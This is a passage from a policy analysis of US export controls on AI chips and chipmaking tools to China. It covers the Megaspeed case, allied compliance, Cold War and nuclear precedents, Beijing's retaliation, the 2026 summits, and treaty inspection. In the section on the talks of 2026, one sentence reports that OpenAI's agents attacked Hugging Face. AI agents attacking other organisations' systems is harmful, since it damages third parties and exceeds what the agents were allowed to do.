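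People who want looser controls usually begin with sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, argues that foreign sales pay for American research and keep specialised suppliers in business, and that a country that builds on American chips tends to adopt American software and services but is hard to win back once it has invested in a rival's. Huawei's AI chip shipments in China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The former congressman voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress loosened the rules about 14 years later. The satellite example applies less well to chips, because several countries could already build satellites, while McGuire thinks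 nobody can remove American technology from advanced chip production.

Another reason for loosening is doubt that very powerful AI is close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts that a blockade might make sense if a few years' delay let American companies reach superintelligence first. But it argues that AI progress has plateaued and that larger training runs bring only modest gains, so the controls deprive American suppliers of the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

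That premise was soon out of date. The article appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities shows no levelling off. The conditional argument in the article's title still stands, however, and would become attractive again if progress did slow.

The argument for tighter controls is mainly that they would protect the American lead. Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, thinks computing power will probably decide the competition. In response to the point about market share, he says Chinese companies would use the chips to build better models and cloud services, then sell those to other countries. McGuire adds that American AI companies can't get enough chips themselves. Both men want American developers to keep advancing AI rather than halt.

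### November 2026

The Megaspeed case shows how much enforcement depends on a few officials. US authorities suspect the Singapore company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security began investigating it in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. According to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, White House and intelligence officials had urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick since autumn 2025 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. People familiar with the discussions said he resisted because he feared worsening trade tensions with China.

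Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the dispute public on 13 November, when he said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The Commerce Department denied an earlier report that Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

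Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting extramarital affairs, one of them reportedly with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the allegation. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days later. President Trump had called for his return and took credit for it, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

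US policy changed in those weeks, although China's AI capabilities hardly did. The rule on remote access came out on 16 November. Congress revived three bills that had been under discussion for months, and supporters tried to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over export licences.
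- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would give allies a period to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, after which Washington would impose its own rules on their companies.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the leaders of both chambers and of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include all three in the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support against a milder bill that would have given American customers priority for its chips, and Congress dropped it. Nvidia and other companies had also called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. Three days before Huang faced senators in December, Nvidia announced that it would require many of its foreign data-centre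 customers to install software that can locate its chips.

Negotiators weakened the MATCH Act. An earlier text would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Under the new text, ASML would need a US licence to service them, so the measure's strength would depend on whoever runs the Commerce Department.

Putting controls into law should make them last longer, since a president can't repeal a statute as easily as a regulation. But a scandal and an election that gave the Democrats control of Congress led to all this, and another scandal or election could have the opposite effect. The 18 months in the AI Overwatch Act is about as long as the shortest delays calculated in the previous section, and a tiny fraction of a halt lasting decades.

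### The Netherlands and Japan

The Netherlands has matched US controls more closely than its public complaints suggest. Besides withholding licences for EUV machines, the Dutch government has required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines since September 2023. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older ASML models, which only Washington had restricted until then, according to Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment, as announced in Government of the Netherlands' *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025).

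Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its list covers much of the same machinery as the American one, including tools for cleaning, etching and depositing layers, but the Japanese rules don't name China.

The countries' controls differ most in which buyers they cover. Washington restricts sales to particular Chinese chipmakers, while Japanese and Dutch companies could often keep selling those firms any machine that their own governments hadn't listed. According to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, a congressional investigation found that Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. These purchases were all legal. The investigators' report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, adds that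 ASML sold most of that year's immersion DUV machines to China and that the United States had itself licensed equipment for SMIC after blacklisting it.

Both countries have large sales to China to lose. China provided up to 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% of ASML's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). China's share of ASML's revenue was 33% in 2025, and the company expects it to be about 20% in 2026 because AI companies elsewhere are buying so much. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a complete servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15%, which would have been almost €5 billion in 2025.

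The Dutch government objects to the method as much as to the cost. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the MATCH Act went much too far (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The bill's original text gave allies 150 days to comply, IO+ reports, while the Dutch prefer to judge each licence application separately. Washington could probably force compliance through the foreign direct product rule. But Dutch officials would have to do much of the work of detecting evasion, and a government that complies under threat has little reason to look hard for it.

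Washington's policy changes make this worse. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese planning depends on a stable American position, which allies haven't had. It is hard to ask Tokyo Electron to give up two-fifths of its sales while Nvidia seeks permission to sell H200s to China.

### South Korea and Taiwan

The restriction on selling South Korean high-bandwidth memory to China comes mainly from US law. Complying costs South Korea little at present, because Nvidia and its rivals buy as much of this memory as SK Hynix and Samsung can make. The two companies' factories in China are a more serious worry. They make a large share of the companies' ordinary memory and storage chips and need American permission to import tools, so both Washington and Beijing have leverage over Seoul.

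Taiwan is probably the most dependable of the four. It relies on American military support against China, which claims the island, and TSMC earns far more from American customers than from Chinese ones. Since June 2025 Taiwanese companies have needed a licence to export to Huawei or SMIC. TSMC's earlier production of Huawei's dies suggests that deception is a greater danger in Taiwan than a change of policy.

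Enforcement also depends on countries that don't control the supply. Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed, but they say Singapore doesn't enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. It expects companies to take those rules into account.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

Western governments have kept a technology embargo in place for decades before. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which agreed on lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. Japan joined in 1952. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members decided by consensus, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. It lasted until 1994, three years after the Soviet Union broke up.

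Estimates from the 1980s generally put Soviet chips and computers several years behind Western ones, and sometimes as much as a decade. In the late 1960s Soviet planners dropped several of their own computer designs to copy IBM's System/360. The embargo surely contributed to the lag, but so did central planning, and historians can't cleanly separate their effects. The embargo didn't stop the Soviet Union from building hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles or a space programme.

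The Soviet Union persistently evaded Western controls. In the early 1980s a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on a Soviet programme to buy and steal Western technology. At about the same time, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, with control systems from Norway's Kongsberg. The sale became public only in 1987.

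The allies also had disputes similar to the Dutch case. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy defied him, and some ordered their companies to deliver. Reagan dropped the sanctions that November. The allies had also disagreed over China, on which CoCom imposed a stricter embargo than on the Soviet Union during the Korean War. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 to increase its trade.

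CoCom is good evidence that an alliance can maintain some controls for 45 years, which would mean a yearly risk of collapse well below 10%. But its members shortened the lists considerably in 1954 and 1958, and later released older computers as better ones appeared. That made sense because CoCom was meant to preserve a technological lead. A cap on AI capability couldn't be loosened in the same way, since better methods make old chips more dangerous. A 20-year halt would need a list that grew longer every few years, and each addition would stop some member from selling a product it had been free to sell.

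The CoCom countries also gave up much less trade. The Soviet bloc was a minor customer for most of them, and they feared a Soviet army in the middle of Europe. China buys a fifth or more of what the leading toolmakers sell, and Dutch voters feel less threatened by it. But chip controls involve fewer suppliers than CoCom's did. A Soviet buyer refused by one machine-tool maker could try another, while only ASML makes EUV machines.

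### Nuclear supplies

China itself has overcome a supplier's refusal. Moscow agreed in 1957 to help it build nuclear weapons and to provide a sample bomb. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter, and its first hydrogen bomb less than three years after that. The refusal delayed China, perhaps by a few years, at a time when it was suffering a famine and had a far poorer economy than it has now.

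Before the break, however, Soviet engineers had helped to start the Lanzhou plant that enriched the uranium for China's first test, and had trained Chinese staff. Chinese factories likewise already have hundreds of DUV machines, which suggests that a cut-off may not work quickly. The suppliers have done better with EUV lithography. The Dutch have withheld it since 2019, longer than the time between Moscow's letter and the bomb, and China still has only a prototype. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas a bomb needs a fixed amount of uranium or plutonium.

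After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit sales of sensitive equipment. Pakistan got round the limits with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and with parts from European firms, and tested weapons in 1998. North Korea first tested one in 2006. Those programmes took a long time, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but supply controls were never the only thing limiting the number. Most countries had also accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes.

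Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. That should make evasion harder, but it doesn't stop the supplier countries from deciding to loosen the controls themselves. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The United States had pushed for the exemption because it wanted closer relations and nuclear trade.

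### Policing a rival during a halt

Strong demand for AI chips outside China currently makes up for the sales that the controlling countries give up there. ASML reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion in October 2026, and its Chinese customers matter less each year. A halt would remove much of the demand outside China. If ASML's sales outside China fell by a third, China's share of its remaining sales would rise from 20% to 27%, even if ASML sold no more machines there. SK Hynix and Samsung would have spare memory to sell, and the most eager buyers would be Chinese. Enforcement would also cost more, because the controls would have to be tight enough to hold a cap, while today's only slow China down.

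Each supplier would also bear the full cost of its own restraint, while everyone would share the danger if it lapsed. ASML or Tokyo Electron could reason that one more shipment makes little difference, and each government would hear that argument from a large employer. American companies would still have to stay out of the Chinese market after giving up frontier AI at home.

A halt would also remove much of the current support for controls. Feith and McGuire want to stay ahead of China, and many of their allies in Congress would oppose any halt that binds American companies. The argument that American developers need every chip would no longer apply. If the halt worked, nobody would be approaching superintelligence, and Brookings recommended loosening the controls in that case. Every uneventful year would make the controls look less necessary. The head of a major American AI company told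 Mallaby a few years ago that leaks didn't matter because slowing China for three or four years would be enough to win, but a halt would have no such end point.

One reply is that governments that had agreed to stop their own most profitable industry would presumably be far more frightened than any government is now, and frightened governments police exports seriously. Fear of Soviet power held CoCom together through many quarrels over trade, but Soviet actions in Berlin, Budapest and Prague visibly renewed that fear. A halt might follow one terrible accident, and its members would then have to keep acting on the memory of it for decades while their own experts assured them that the next accident had been prevented.

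## How would Beijing respond, and do controls help or hurt an agreement?

Governments that keep chip controls in place also have to withstand China's retaliation. Since 2024, China has answered American export controls with its own, which is fairly good evidence of how it responds to limits on its chip supply. But nobody has yet told Beijing to stay below a fixed level of AI capability, so we can only infer how it would respond to that demand.

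### Retaliation so far

In December 2024, when the Biden administration extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also banned selling American military users any goods that have both civilian and military uses. Factories need the three materials for chips, satellites and weapons. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) gives US government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium and 36% of its mined antimony.

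Rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, gave Beijing more leverage. In April 2025 China put seven of them under export control during the dispute over President Trump's tariffs. That September, Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and in October Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, and both governments then shelved their measures, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts.

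Retaliation therefore helped undo an American export control within about two months. Washington kept its controls on the best chips and on chipmaking equipment, but the rule it gave up had closed a loophole, and a cap on Chinese AI would depend on many such rules.

China's rare earth exports in May 2026, six months after the truce, were still roughly half their level before the restrictions, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). In August Beijing tightened its export controls on drones and their main components, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presents these measures as a response to American restrictions on Chinese companies.

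Beijing first responded to the November 2026 rule on remote access with threats. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion" the next day and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

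A week later Beijing made a conciliatory move, extending the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), notes that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to the American military remain. She adds that the new date is close to 10 January, when the tariff truce ends. Beijing can therefore bring the ban back soon if the talks go badly.

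On 30 November, China announced that companies would need licences to export many walking and wheeled robots, along with their joints and software, from 29 December. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) cites an estimate that the actuators for one humanoid robot cost about $22,000 in China and $58,000 elsewhere. The announcement came two weeks after the chip rule but may not be a response to it, because the United States had banned foreign humanoid robots in July, and in October Trump had called imported industrial robots a threat to national security.

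China can also pressure exporters, which do most of the day-to-day enforcement of the controls. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, American agencies warned in a 30 November advisory that firms in China risk penalties there for complying with US export controls. Beijing replied that its laws target no particular country and that law-abiding firms have nothing to fear.

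Beijing has so far responded less forcefully than it could. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks it wants to stay on good terms with Trump because others in Washington would go further. She told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV as *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. Kyle Chan of Brookings instead thinks Beijing is holding back because it has become more confident in its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The article cites a forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

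Neither reason would necessarily hold if Washington tried to impose a permanent cap. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that even the MATCH Act, the bill to restrict chipmaking equipment, would probably cross a "pretty big red line". If Beijing believed it was about to lose access to the most important technology of the century, it would have little reason to hold back its strongest retaliation.

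### How Beijing heard Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called Amodei's first essay on pacing a "Cold War playbook". According to Reuters, the newspaper's editorial claimed that Amodei really wanted to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

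The Global Times often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, so its editorial is weak evidence of Beijing's negotiating position. But Amodei made the accusation easy by asking for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, under a plan that let American companies keep improving their models.

The accusation would be harder to sustain if American companies stopped too and Beijing believed they had. But export controls would give Chinese officials no way to check, and Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. If the controlling countries announced a halt for themselves and imposed one on China through export controls, Beijing could therefore see it as a limit on China alone.

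### Possible responses to a one-sided limit

Beijing would most likely respond by pooling its chips in a single state project. This is conjecture, but pooling them would require only a decision within China. The earlier calculation suggested that putting a million H100-equivalents into one training run would halve a delay of 2.6 years. The secret laboratory in Shenzhen that built a prototype EUV machine is evidence that the state can organise such a project, though a laboratory is much easier to set up than a cluster of that size.

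The laboratory, whose engineers worked under false names, is also evidence that China can hide important research. A large data centre uses far more electricity and is harder to hide. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state AI facilities probably don't exist today, but that governments may build them once they understand what is at stake. A declared cap would give China a reason to build them.

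The evidence that Beijing would try to steal model parameters is mixed. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, and Anthropic has attributed a wide hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. These cases show that Chinese actors are willing to take American technology and skilled at breaking into networks. Neither case involved stealing a leading model's parameters, so the claim is still conjecture, though a plausible one.

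A threat of force is the most speculative response. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI with chips made there. In November, the Chinese ministries spoke only of measures and countermeasures. The scenario also depends on American companies racing ahead, so a halt would remove much of the motive if Beijing believed it was real and not a cover for secret American work.

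The greatest danger to a cap is that Beijing secretly pools chips. Cutting off rare earths works only if the countries imposing controls give in, and they could stockpile rare earths beforehand. Pooling chips works whatever those countries do, and concealment delays their discovery of it.

### Do controls bring China to the table?

Anthropic believes the prospects for talks with China are best when the American lead is large. A country that expects to lose a race has more to gain from an agreement to slow it, and a leader can offer access to its technology in return for cooperation. Anthropic also expects a comfortable lead to leave more room for caution. In November, Amodei welcomed the new US-China arrangement for reporting AI incidents while asking Washington to keep its export controls.

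The Cairo Review essay argues the reverse, that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will keep doing so. Its author took part in AI safety meetings with Chinese officials and experts at the Paris summit in 2025. The essay argues that no set of rules can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, which the controls treat as adversaries. It also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and predicts that isolating Beijing will not make it give in.

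The order of events may matter as much as the controls themselves. Western governments imposed their heaviest sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, so Moscow knew why it was being punished. Washington, however, restricted China's access to chips without first offering an agreement on AI that China could accept or refuse. Beijing therefore has no particular act it could reverse to have the controls lifted, and may reasonably conclude that they would remain however it behaved.

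### The talks of 2026

The summits of 2026 offer a rough test of both arguments. In January, Washington opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200. If loosening controls made Beijing more willing to agree, the May summit in Beijing should have gone well. According to Tech Times, it produced no signed document on a proposed framework for governing AI, and none of the ten approved Chinese buyers had received an H200.

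In September, with the main controls still in force, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House's deadline for the first meeting was November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's list of results from the summit did not mention export controls. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

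The dialogue makes the Cairo Review essay's claim look too strong, because controls did not stop Beijing from talking. It is much weaker evidence that controls led Beijing to talk. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two summits, and fear of similar incidents may explain the progress better than anything Washington did about chips. Both governments also wanted to prolong a trade truce. Agreeing to report accidents is also a much smaller concession for China than accepting a limit on what it may build.

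Controls work as leverage only if Washington is willing to trade them. In September the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US had taken national-security export controls "off the table". Trading them away would be especially hard for governments that wanted a cap, since they couldn't recover chips already sold if the agreement failed.

Trump's remarks at the September summit also count against the idea that a lead makes the leader cautious. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", and said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because they were behind. If he was right, Anthropic is correct that an American lead makes China keener on limits. But the limits China wants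 would also bind the United States, and the lead made Trump less interested in those.

The November summit was a harder test, because the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The talks went ahead, chips did not appear in China's account of them, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make. In November 2024, when chip controls were already two years old, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises seem possible with or without controls. Nobody has explained how either country would check that the other was keeping them.

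The summit also affected the controls. CNA cites American press reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him as explaining, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He told Fox News that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such sales would fit a policy of keeping a lead over China but would be a serious lapse in a policy of capping its AI capability.

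Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks talks on AI safety have become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because Chinese officials see a divided administration and don't know whom to talk to. Controls that change with quarrels in Washington are probably worse for negotiation than strict but predictable ones, because Beijing can't bargain over controls if it can't tell what would lead Washington to tighten or relax them.

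### Controls after an agreement

MIRI's draft treaty also relies on export controls, but only after the United States and China have agreed to limit themselves. Their coalition would then withhold chips and chipmaking equipment mainly from states outside it. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join, partly because members could get access to AI computing for permitted uses.

Export controls could work better if China joined an agreement. Huawei already makes hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year. If China stayed out, Huawei could eventually sell some of them to any country the controls had cut off. As a member, China would have to stop such sales and help catch smugglers. The states still outside would have no large supplier and no advanced chip industry of their own, so they would depend on imports far more than China does. The controls would also no longer have to keep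 a country with China's factories and researchers below a limit.

Existing controls could make such an agreement easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so if China had a smaller stock, inspectors would have fewer chips to find and China would have fewer to use if it broke the agreement. But controls also push buyers into the black market. Nvidia has records of its legal sales, while smugglers falsify theirs. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which suggests how many chips even an honest inventory could miss.

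If export controls and sanctions failed to stop a country outside the treaty, Scher and colleagues would let coalition members use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. The Cairo Review essay warns of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres even without a treaty, if either country thought the other was about to win. Countries using export controls to cap China's AI capability would face the same temptation if the cap were failing. Once they sabotaged or bombed a Chinese data centre, export controls would no longer be maintaining the cap alone. Controls would also lose their main attraction, which is that they need no cooperation from Beijing and carry little risk of war.

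### What inspectors could do that controls cannot

Export controls restrict what crosses China's border, but how capable its AI becomes depends mostly on what happens inside the country. Inspectors under a treaty like the one MIRI proposes would monitor activity there.

| | Export controls | Inspection inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips China already has | No effect, except on repairs and spare parts | Inspectors locate them from sales records, power use, whistleblowers and short-notice visits |
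| Chips China makes | Slow production by withholding machines and memory | Inspectors count them from the factory onwards |
| What the chips are doing | No information | Inspectors distinguish training new models from running existing ones |
| Better methods | Slow research by making experiments scarcer | Interviews with researchers, and checks that permitted training uses approved methods |
| China openly refuses to comply | Controls continue | Inspections end when Beijing expels the inspectors |
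| Proof that America has stopped | None | Chinese inspectors check American data centres |

Better methods make the difference larger each year. If they became three times as efficient every year, the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites could do in five years what about 3,900 can do today. Customs officers can't stop every pair of servers. Inspectors would struggle too, which is why the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier.

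Inspection also has serious weaknesses. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because nobody has finished building tamper-resistant remote monitoring. That access could expose commercial and military secrets in both countries. Inspectors could also miss a hidden site. A country that openly broke the agreement might move quickly with the chips it already had, while one that had never received them would first have to make them. So even a government that trusted the inspectors would have some reason to limit how many chips China held.

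The 2026 incident channel lets each government decide what to report, so it falls far short of inspection. Still, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones later, as past arms-control agreements did. Chatham House suggests that Washington could meanwhile check who uses advanced models through the cloud and limit what those users can ask the models to do. These measures would make American models harder for Chinese users to exploit but wouldn't affect Chinese models running on chips in China.
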